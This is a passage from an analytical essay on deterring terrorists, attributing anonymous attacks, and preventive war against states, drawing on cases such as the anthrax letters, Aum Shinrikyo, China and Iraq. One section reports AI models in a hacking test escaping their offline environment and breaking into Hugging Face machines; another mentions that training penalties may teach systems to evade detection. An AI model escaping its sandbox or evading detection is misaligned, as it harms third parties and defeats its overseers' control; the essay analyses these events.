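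Trager and Zagorcheva answer the return address problem by arguing that a state can put a group's goals further out of reach without finding every member, for instance by giving aid to the government the group is fighting. This does not help when nobody knows which group was responsible for an attack, a case covered in "Attackers who cannot be identified".

They concede that groups in the bottom right-hand corner of the table cannot be deterred. These groups are highly motivated and want exactly what the state most wants to avoid, so there is no bargain for a threat to enforce. They think that few groups belong there, and that for the United States only parts of the al-Qaeda network do. They also warn that such a group may go quiet because it is saving its strength for a larger attack, and that the state may mistake this for success. This warning matters more as weapons improve.

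### The bomber and the organisation

A suicide bomber is the standard example of an undeterrable person, but he seldom works alone. For his book *Dying to Win* (2005), the political scientist Robert Pape collected every suicide attack he could find from 1980 to 2003. Trager and Zagorcheva count 41 attacks on his list in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 from 2000 to 2003. Pape classed all but 14 of these 315 attacks as part of organised campaigns. He argued that groups chose the method because it had forced democracies to make concessions, above all to withdraw troops from land the groups saw as their own.

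Both sides of the debate can cite Pape. Critics of deterrence quote his statement that many terrorists are "willing to die, and so not deterred by fear of punishment", but his theory is about leaders who send other people to die and want something in return. A threat may convince those leaders that they will lose more than they gain from the campaign, even though it can't frighten the bomber.

How well the campaigns worked is open to dispute. Scott Ashworth and three other political scientists objected in 2008 that Pape had studied only groups that used suicide attacks, so he couldn't show what made groups adopt them. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the simpler finding that organisations planned nearly all the attacks.

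Wilner points out that terrorist groups have to recruit, train, arm and pay people, and that they depend on outsiders for money and approval. Each of these needs gives a state something to threaten. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that frightening off individual recruits does little harm to a group that can easily replace them, so states should threaten the people it can't replace.

Two decades of research have followed this approach. Sin (2024) reviews it in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* and asks scholars to be clearer about whether they want to stop a group from using one tactic or from using terrorism at all. Killing a leader might serve either aim, and might achieve the first but not the second. One study he lists, by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues (2023), found that in European Union countries more arrests and convictions reduced terrorism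 but longer sentences did not, which is close to what criminologists have found for ordinary crime. The evidence in this field is indirect, though, because, as Wilner says, it is hard to observe an attack that did not happen, and harder to show that a threat was the reason.

All of these replies assume that the attacker needs other people. If a technology allowed one person to do what now takes an organisation, there would be no leaders with plans to protect and perhaps no financiers with money to lose. The hopeful findings about terrorist groups would then have little bearing on the killers Bostrom has in mind.

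### Four hard cases

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese sect **Aum Shinrikyo** released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and sickening thousands. Torres cites the sect as an example of a group that tried to start the apocalypse. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a third world war that only people of great karma and those under the sect's protection would survive.

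Yet Aum's members behaved like people with something to lose. Those who released the gas had drivers waiting to take them away, and Asahara hid in a concealed space until the police found him two months later. The police were about to raid the sect, and Japanese courts found that he had ordered the attack to disrupt the raid. In terms of the inequality, he expected to lose a great deal whether or not he attacked, so *q* and *c* were both high. The threat of police action hurried the attack along. An earlier and quieter threat might have worked, at a time when he still had a reason to hold back. ("How many people could and would cause mass death" covers why the sect did not kill more.)

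On 24 March 2015, Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit on a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. He had no known political aim and, as far as anyone can tell, no wish to harm humanity. He was probably trying to kill himself and did not care, or did not let himself care, who died with him.

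No threat of punishment could have stopped Lubitz from deliberately crashing the plane, but he was very sensitive to the threat of losing his licence. The French investigators reported in 2016 that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Lubitz did not tell his employer. If he had, he would probably have lost his licence, and with it his career and income. The rule that grounds sick pilots therefore gave him a reason to hide his illness and keep flying.

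**The Palm Springs bomber.** On 17 May 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion injured four people and killed only him. The FBI called it terrorism. Bartkus was an anti-natalist, meaning he thought it wrong to bring people into existence. Writings that investigators linked to him went further, expressing hope for the end of life on Earth.

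Someone who sees life itself as the harm comes close to the corner of the table where no bargain is possible. Prison could not have worried the attacker much if he meant to die. That left only his cause to threaten, and the attack damaged it, since other anti-natalists quickly condemned what he did. There is no sign that he considered this. He did need materials from someone else, and the section "Deterring suppliers, helpers and host states" discusses the man accused of providing them.

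**Mass shooters.** Many of these attackers want to die. The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley built a database of 172 people who shot and killed four or more others in public places in the United States from 1966 to 2019. According to a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, 30 per cent were suicidal before the attack and another 39 per cent during it, or about 119 people in all. The FBI studied 63 active shooters and found that 30 of them (48 per cent) had thought about suicide or shown suicidal behaviour at some time before the attack. In an earlier FBI count of 160 active-shooter incidents from 2000 to 2013, the shooter killed himself in 64 (40 per cent).

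These figures measure different things. A man who thought about suicide years before an attack may have hoped to survive it, while one who had never considered suicide may have decided to die when he heard the sirens. The second man could have killed himself because he was afraid of prison, so a suicide at the scene does not prove that the attacker was indifferent to punishment.

Not everyone in the remaining 31 per cent of the Peterson and Densley database counts as deterrable either. These people, about 53 in all, showed no sign of wanting to die, lived in a country with very long prison sentences and the death penalty, and attacked anyway. Some may have acted in a rage, and others may have thought the fame was worth the punishment. None of these datasets can show how many people considered a mass shooting and decided against it because of the punishment. If the threat of punishment stops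 some people who are not suicidal, suicidal people must make up a larger share of attackers than of those tempted to attack.

### Who would destroy the world

Torres asks who would press a button that ended the world. To want human extinction, a person has to be willing to die and also want everyone else dead, traits Torres calls suicidal and omnicidal. Very few actors have both. Suicide bombers normally die so that their own people can flourish, and states try to survive. Torres found groups that had tried to bring about the end of the world and groups that had killed themselves together, such as the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997, but no notable group that had done both.

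*Agential Risks* lists five types of agent that might cause a catastrophe on purpose: superintelligent machines, people with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. The worry about private grievances rests on cases like the Columbine school shooting of 1999, whose two teenage perpetrators killed 13 people and then themselves. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. This is a bold guess, since hating a school is very different from hating humanity, and it matters because Torres considers this type the most numerous. A shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), adds negative utilitarians, who hold that morality requires reducing suffering as far as possible. Some versions of the view seem to recommend painless extinction, though few if any of its supporters have shown an interest in violence.

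Lawyers and criminologists have separately asked whether punishment could deter an AI agent, meaning a program that pursues goals with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that such programs do not by default value money or freedom, so a fine or a prison term threatens nothing they value. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent can pursue goals without feeling fear or desire, so a penalty that blocks those goals might still affect what it does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that punishment would deter such agents, because their motives may be very unlike ours and people may be unable to switch off the most capable ones. Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) likewise questions whether theories of human crime will apply to machines. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares recorded incidents and finds no case of classical deterrence, in which an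 offender holds back because it expects a sanction. It also warns that penalties during training may teach a system to evade detection. Many proposals therefore direct the threat at people. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) summarises a proposal by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch to name a responsible person to answer for an AI's crimes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests duties for developers and users, and strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for whoever deploys the agent.

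Sorting people by motive is difficult. *Agential Risks* lists the Islamic State among the apocalyptic groups, which might welcome the end of the world. In the shorter article of the same year, Torres argues that the Islamic State would not use weapons of total destruction, because they would ruin its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. Both descriptions are partly true, and the group's motive alone doesn't settle what it would do.

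Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts agents by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. Torres considers these aims largely independent of motive, so an environmentalist and a religious believer might share an aim, while two environmentalists might have different ones.

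Aims are a better guide than motives to whether a threat could work, because they show who expects to be alive afterwards. A person who seeks human extinction has given up everything a court could take. Someone who wants to kill a billion people or bring down industrial society may look forward to living in the aftermath, and so have a life and a future to lose. Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at the deaths of 15 per cent of the world's population, so the people who might cause it include many who would fail Torres's test for extinction, and some whom a threat could deter.

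Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, belongs to this group. He wanted to destroy technological civilisation, and Torres thinks that he too would have pressed the button. He was not suicidal and had much to fear from punishment. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people with bombs, taking great care to leave nothing that would identify him, and he carried on because he expected to escape punishment.

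## Attackers who cannot be identified

The Unabomber was identified only after he pressed two newspapers to publish his manifesto in 1995. His brother recognised the ideas in it, and the FBI arrested the bomber the following year.

In Becker's terms, an anonymous attacker faces a punishment that would feel severe (a high *f*) but is unlikely (a low *p*). Better investigation can raise *p*. That would not have deterred the dying man in "When a threat of punishment works", because even certain imprisonment would have felt like a small loss to him. But the other man in that example feared prison, and he would hold back if the police could raise his chance of punishment above one in three.

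Because *p* is the attacker's own estimate, secret improvements in detection do not deter him. The state has to let potential attackers know that it can trace attacks, but doing so may also tell them what to avoid.

### Blaming the wrong person

Investigators can also blame an innocent person. This weakens deterrence because the guilty person escapes and staying innocent becomes less safe. Wrongful blame raises *q*, the probability of punishment for someone who does not attack, in the inequality (*p* − *q*) × *f* > *g* + *c*.

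Suppose that three men have the means to carry out an attack, and that exactly one of them will do so. If the first man holds back, one of the others will attack instead. Investigators always blame one of the three, choosing the guilty man 70 per cent of the time and each innocent man 15 per cent of the time, and the penalty is 30 years in prison. The first man's expected punishment is 21 years if he attacks and 4.5 years if he doesn't, so attacking adds only 16.5 years, or 55 per cent of the penalty. If the attack is worth 18 years in prison to him, he will attack. He would have held back if innocent men were never punished, because attacking would then have added the full 21 years.

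The table shows how the threat weakens as the investigators get worse. (All the figures are invented.)

| Chance of blaming the guilty man | Chance of blaming each innocent man | Share of the penalty that deters | Years, for a 30-year penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 85% | 25.5 |
| 70% | 15% | 55% | 16.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 7.5 |
| 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 0% | 0 |

In the last row the investigators are guessing, and even an enormous penalty would deter nobody.

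The example depends on one man's attack replacing another's. If a rival were going to attack as well, the first man would run the same risk of being wrongly blamed for the rival's attack whatever he did, so that risk would not affect his choice. The threat's deterrent effect would then be about 70 per cent of the penalty.

### A defender with several suspects

The suspects' behaviour also affects whom investigators blame. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, which is all the evidence about whether an attack happened and who did it. She decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. She gains from punishing the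 guilty attacker and loses from punishing an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is sure enough of someone's guilt.

The attacker knows what an attack is worth to him, and he compares this with how much attacking would add to his risk of retaliation. If retaliation costs him 1 and the attack is worth *x*, he attacks when

*x* > Σ (*a* − *b*) × *r*

For each possible signal, *a* is the chance that the defender sees it if he attacks, *b* is the chance that she sees it if nobody does, and *r* is the chance that she then retaliates against him. The formula sums over all the signals. It has the same form as *p* − *q*, except that nobody else attacks if he holds back, so he subtracts only the risk of punishment after a false alarm.

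Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors:

- **False alarm:** the defender sees an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database. Hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch had been simulating a Russian attack.
- **Detection failure:** the defender misses a real attack. For more than a year, Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence and domestic sabotage when the Stuxnet computer worm was damaging its nuclear centrifuges.
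- **Misidentification:** the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where they seemed to originate. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

When an attack can be blamed on the wrong party, one attacker's behaviour affects another's. Suppose the evidence after an attack fits two suspects equally well. If they attack equally often, the defender should think each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If one starts to attack three times as often as the other, suspicion of the quieter one falls to 25 per cent. He is now less likely to face retaliation, so he attacks more often too. Baliga and colleagues describe him as hiding behind the more aggressive attacker. An attacker can also shift suspicion deliberately by imitating someone else in a false-flag operation.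 According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers are most tempted to imitate aggressive suspects whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Better detection can make matters worse if it turns up attacks that are hard to attribute. In an example from the paper, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In any period, there is an equal chance that Israel can attack, that Saudi Arabia can, or that neither can. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

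At first, Iran fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. It also fails to detect a third of Saudi attacks. Another third look Israeli and the rest look Saudi. Israel attacks at four in five of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76 per cent likely to be Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi.

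Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these look Saudi. It can no longer be sure who is behind the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia, no longer facing retaliation, attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are therefore Saudi, and Iran's confidence that Israel is behind them falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating for these as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. The chance of an attack in any period rises from 43 to 67 per cent.

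Seeking more certainty about who is responsible can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States will retaliate for attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, even though some are false alarms. American officials then discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but they can find it in only a quarter of those hackers' attacks. When the code is missing, officials become more doubtful that North Korea was responsible and retaliate less. In the paper's numerical version, North Korea goes from attacking at a quarter of its opportunities to attacking at a third.

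Better investigation can still strengthen deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms always does so, as does detecting more attacks when the defender can attribute the newly detected ones correctly. If the attackers' behaviour stayed the same, more information could only help the defender. The two perverse results arise because attackers know what the defender can detect and adjust to it.

A defender who can commit to a policy in advance does better, because she can promise to retaliate in cases where she would otherwise hesitate. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an article on American policy, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. Criminal courts similarly punish severely, but only after strong proof. The drawback is that an attacker who leaves ambiguous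 evidence may go unpunished.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The notes inside carried the date of the 11 September attacks and ended with "Allah is great". According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know at first whether a state, a terrorist organisation or a lone individual was responsible. They spent more than 600,000 hours on the case, conducted over 10,000 interviews and examined more than 1,000 possible suspects.

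The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American military researchers had kept since 1981. Steven Hatfill had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland from 1997 to 1999 and had access to the strain. He had also filled several prescriptions for the main anthrax antibiotic in 2001, though he had an infection it could treat. In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly named him as a person of interest (ABC News, *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million*, 2008). Some investigators later said that leaks and a premature fixation on one suspect had undermined the case (Willman, *Leaks, Focus on Single Suspect Undercut Anthrax Probe*, 2008).

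Hatfill sued the government over its disclosures about him. In June 2008 it agreed to pay him $2.825 million and buy him an annuity of $150,000 a year, without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs* (2008). That August the department told his lawyer that he had not been involved, UPI (2008) reported. For six years he had borne much of the harm of being a suspect, which is *q* in the inequality.

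By then the FBI was investigating Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the same institute. In 2007, after years of developing new genetic tests, investigators had concluded that the spores descended from a single flask that Ivins had created and maintained. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept it. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment of Ivins when he took an overdose, and he died on 29 July 2008. The department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010, without the evidence against him ever being tested at trial.

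The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its scientific work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The panel also disputed the strength of the evidence that Ivins had submitted a misleading sample to the FBI's collection. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the panel's chair described the evidence as "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

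The panel did not assess the rest of the evidence or take a view on anyone's guilt. The Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* argued that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins and that science rarely solves a case alone. This reply is partly fair, since the summary also relies on his laboratory hours, his emails and his statements to others. But much of the investigation focused on him because of the flask, so doubts about the genetic link also affect the rest of the case.

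If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the threat of punishment was weak even though investigators found him. The notes in the letters were a false flag that exploited fear of al-Qaeda. He remained free for almost seven years, and to someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a sentence that begins in seven years feels about half as long as one that begins today. When investigators closed in, he avoided trial by killing himself. If the department was wrong, the real attacker has never been punished.

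### What forensic science can trace

Microbial forensics, the field that grew out of this case, compares the genetic markers of a germ used in an attack with those of laboratory samples. It can identify a strain and narrow its possible sources. In the anthrax case it helped clear Hatfill and gave investigators a short list of people to examine. Newer methods are more sensitive than those the FBI used, but investigators still need the right samples to find a match, and they need to know how often similar mutations arise by chance to interpret it.

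The genetic testing in the FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks had weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit for the US Congress, found that the FBI's contractors had generally validated their tests but had no common framework for doing so. One test had a false-negative rate of 43 per cent, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. A later audit questioned whether the government's bioforensic abilities had improved since the attacks, according to HSToday's *DHS, FBI Need to Conduct Formal Bioforensics Capability Gaps Analyses*. The Department of Homeland Security planned improvements by 2025, ExecutiveGov reported, but still needed better reference samples and a statistical framework that would let experts explain their results in court.

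Genetic-engineering attribution tries to identify who designed a modified organism. Laboratories tend to reuse favourite pieces of DNA and ways of assembling them, and software can learn to associate these habits with particular laboratories. The method gives a list of likely designers, not proof, and it works best on laboratories whose earlier designs are in its database. A newcomer may not resemble any of them, and a careful attacker could copy someone else's habits. The method cannot help if the organism was not genetically engineered, as with the anthrax in the 2001 letters.

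Nuclear forensics examines the isotopes and impurities in seized material or in the debris of an explosion. It can show whether a weapon used plutonium or uranium and give clues to how the material was produced. To identify the producer, investigators must compare the sample with known materials, and states often keep information about theirs secret. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) urged the United States to develop the best attribution it could, but judged it uncertain whether this would deter anonymous attacks. Even a perfect match would identify the source of the material but not necessarily the attacker, who might have stolen it.

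### How often investigators solve large attacks

The record for terrorism in general is more encouraging. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) used a decade of incidents from the Global Terrorism Database to measure how often perpetrators were identified. The rate was 40 per cent for attacks that killed four people or fewer and 73 per cent for those that killed more than 100, according to an article by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The article puts the rate at 97 per cent for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. Lieber and Press use these figures to argue that a state could not safely arm terrorists, a question covered in "Deterring suppliers, helpers and host states".

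The figures suggest that the largest attacks are the hardest to get away with, probably because governments put far more effort into solving them. When attackers are identified 97 per cent of the time, anonymity gives almost no protection to someone who fears punishment. But many terrorist groups claim their attacks for publicity, so the rates may overstate the chance of identifying someone who tries to stay hidden. The anthrax letters killed five people, too few to count towards the 97 per cent figure.

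An attack with a disease might be harder to trace than a bombing. If doctors mistook it for a natural outbreak, nobody would start looking for a culprit until the evidence was old. If it killed a large share of the population, few investigators might survive. The relationship between deaths and attribution in Lieber and Press's data may therefore not hold for the attacks that worry Bostrom most.

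### The Hugging Face intrusion

Finding the source of an attack can take time even when those responsible are willing to help, because they may not know they caused it. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

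The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, as Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reported. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after that announcement. The next day it told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

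In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker always knows what he has done, and a threat works by changing his decision to attack. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, so there was no decision for a threat of retaliation to change. (The section "Who counts as undeterrable" mentions the separate question of whether punishment could deter the AI agents themselves.) The prospect of a penalty could still have made the company more careful, as in Shavell's work on accidents. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that analysts criticised OpenAI for not fully isolating its test environment.

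OpenAI held much of the evidence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked the company for complete records of what the agent had done so that independent researchers could study them. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. A company that discovers such an attack first may be tempted to say nothing, especially if admitting it would bring a heavy penalty. The law can weaken that temptation by punishing concealment more severely than the original failure, but this works only if investigators have some chance of discovering the attack themselves.

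## States judged irrational or undeterrable

Satellites and radar show where a nuclear missile came from, so a state that fires one cannot hide as the sender of the anthrax letters did. Those who have called whole states undeterrable have therefore argued instead that the rulers are fanatics or madmen who would accept the destruction of their own country. Officials and commentators have made similar claims about the Soviet Union, China, Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and each time somebody proposed a preventive attack. Those states' later behaviour gives some indication of how well outsiders can recognise an undeterrable actor.

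### Preventive war and pre-emption

Pre-emption means striking first at an enemy who seems about to attack. Preventive war means attacking an enemy who is not about to attack, because he may be more dangerous later. *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, an article from the American military's news service, DVIDS, gives the 1967 Arab-Israeli war as the classic case of pre-emption, since Egypt's army was poised to attack when Israel struck. Historians still argue about whether Egypt intended to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, because Iraq was years from building a nuclear bomb.

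A government that thinks it can deter an enemy has little reason to fight a preventive war. Suppose a hostile state will certainly get nuclear weapons unless someone stops it. Let *d* be the probability that it would then use them, and *L* the number of people who would die if it did. Waiting costs *d* × *L* deaths on average. A preventive war costs *W* deaths and has a probability *s* of keeping the state from ever getting the weapons. If the war fails to do that, the state gets them anyway, with a probability *d′* of using them that the war itself may have changed. War then saves lives only if

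*d* × *L* > *W* + (1 − *s*) × *d′* × *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a nuclear attack would kill ten million people and that a preventive war would kill 100,000 and have an even chance of removing the threat. Let *d* be the chance of an attack if the state is left alone, and *d′* the chance after a war that fails. If both are 5 per cent, waiting leads to 500,000 expected deaths and war to 350,000. If a failed war leaves a vengeful government behind and *d′* rises to 10 per cent, war leads to 600,000 and waiting is better. The choice therefore depends on small differences in numbers that nobody knows. Calling the state undeterrable puts both chances close to one. Waiting then leads to about ten million expected deaths and war to about five million, so war looks right on almost any other assumptions.

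### The Soviet Union

NSC 68, the secret paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War in April 1950, described the Soviet Union as "animated by a new fanatic faith". It warned that by 1954 the Soviets would have enough atomic bombs to be tempted into a surprise attack.

Some people favoured preventive war or the threat of it. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated starting a war to compel peace. Soon afterwards the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman's administration disowned Matthews, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. NSC 68 itself had rejected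 preventive war. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require one, but his official policy ruled it out in 1954.

The United States had a nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union for a long time. The American Prospect (1994) reported that a 1961 intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all on low alert at one test site, when American forces had 185 such missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs.

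Soviet leaders took risks, but they behaved like calculating opponents. They blockaded West Berlin in 1948, approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and put missiles in Cuba in 1962. Stalin and Khrushchev took these steps where they thought the American threat did not apply, and they backed down over Berlin and Cuba when they found that it did. Soviet leaders never attacked the United States or a NATO member, even after they had built tens of thousands of warheads.

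### China

China's leader, Mao Zedong, gave his enemies better evidence that he was irrational or undeterrable. In a speech to the world's communist parties in Moscow, he estimated that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half (Mao, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). If half died, he said, imperialism would be gone and the population would recover within 50 or 100 years.

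The rest of the speech is less alarming. Mao was describing a war the other side had forced on him, and he called the prospect "very scary". He also said the communist countries should use every means to secure fifteen years of peace, because by then they would be too strong for anyone to attack. China had no atomic bomb at the time, only what he called "grenades". A country that can't retaliate has good reason to persuade a stronger one that nuclear threats don't frighten it.

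Western officials took the speech seriously. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations dealt with China's nuclear programme. Specialists at the CIA and the State Department thought Beijing was more dangerous than Moscow. According to his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy believed that a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Kennedy also mused aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities.

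In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, a blockade, conventional bombing, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. The covering note advised against open force unless the Soviet Union cooperated. American officials sounded out the Soviet ambassador and later Khrushchev, and both turned them down.

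Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, was then the first person in the government to ask how China would behave with a bomb. He reasoned that American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, so China was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its territory was under serious attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's argument that even intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry". George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States much more than it would hurt China. The objection has some force, since a country with less to lose is harder to deter, but China's leaders also had cities, armies and a revolution to protect.

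In a second study, finished in April 1964, Johnson examined an attack on China's nuclear sites. He concluded that it would probably delay China's nuclear programme by four or five years, after which China would have rebuilt underground with better air defences. The attack might also miss an important target, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

He was right to worry about missing something. According to Burr and Richelson, American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was too small to make bomb-grade uranium, when it was only months away from doing so. A Nationalist sabotage team might have been able to destroy Baotou, but not Lanzhou at the same time. On 15 October 1964 the analysts estimated that China would test a bomb within six to eight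 months, though they allowed that a test could happen at any time. China tested a uranium bomb the next day.

China immediately promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Burr and Richelson conclude that the bomb did not lead to an onslaught against China's neighbours, and that bombing its nuclear facilities would have done far more harm than good. This is fair, but China was not always as cautious as Johnson expected. In March 1969 its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, although the Soviet Union had vastly more nuclear weapons. That summer Moscow hinted that it might strike China's nuclear sites, and in the autumn Beijing agreed to talks. Mao took alarming risks, but he also responded to threats.

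### Iraq

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration revised American doctrine. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy of 2002, contrasted the "generally status quo, risk-averse" enemy of the Cold War with rogue states whose leaders gambled with their people's lives. In 1950, NSC 68 had warned that this Cold War enemy, the Soviet Union, was driven by a fanatic faith. The 2002 chapter dated Soviet caution especially from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so policymakers in 1950 could not have relied on it.

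The strategy described threats of retaliation as "less likely to work" on the leaders of rogue states, and described only terrorists as beyond deterrence. Record (2003), an American defence analyst, read it much the same way. The larger change concerned timing. Lawyers had usually accepted a first strike only against an imminent attack, most often one revealed by a visible mobilisation of forces. The White House now claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the enemy's attack. It called this pre-emption, but an attack whose time and place are unknown is hard to call imminent, and much of what the strategy allowed was preventive war.

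In the Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy*, defenders of the change pointed out that bin Laden and the Taliban could have expected an American response in 2001 and went ahead anyway. That is weak evidence about whether states can be deterred, because bin Laden misjudged the response and the Taliban hosted him but did not plan the attack.

Bush's administration applied this reasoning to Saddam Hussein, who had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 and used poison gas on Iranians and Kurds. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt disagreed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their *Can Saddam Be Contained* (2002) answered "History says yes". *An unnecessary war* (2003), which they wrote in Prospect, called Saddam's supposed recklessness the "trump card" of those who wanted war, and argued that his past dealings showed him to be "eminently deterrable".

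Much of the history supports the view that Saddam Hussein could be deterred. He didn't defy a clear threat when he invaded Kuwait, because a week earlier the American ambassador had told him that her government had no opinion on his border dispute with the country. He had used gas only on people who couldn't reply in kind. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned him not to use chemical or biological weapons, support terrorism or destroy Kuwait's oilfields. Iraq's chemical weapons stayed in storage throughout the war that followed, although its troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. The warning seems to have deterred the act that Saddam thought most likely to cost him his regime.

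The best evidence that Saddam could not be deterred is his refusal to leave Kuwait when half a million foreign troops were waiting to expel him. Forcing a leader to give up something he has taken is harder than stopping him from taking it, because he has to retreat in public. But Saddam also badly misjudged the Americans, thinking they would not accept heavy casualties.

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The CIA's Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for weapons of mass destruction and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam had hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, and he had let doubts persist partly because he wanted Iran to think he was still armed. The war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

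These findings show that inspections and sanctions had worked better than the invaders believed. They don't show how Saddam would have behaved with a bomb. Walt's later verdict, as The American Conservative's *The Madness of "Preventive" War* quotes it, rests on motive instead. He said that Saddam "was not suicidal", and that using such weapons or giving them away would have brought devastating retaliation. ("Deterring suppliers, helpers and host states" discusses whether a state would arm terrorists.)

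### North Korea

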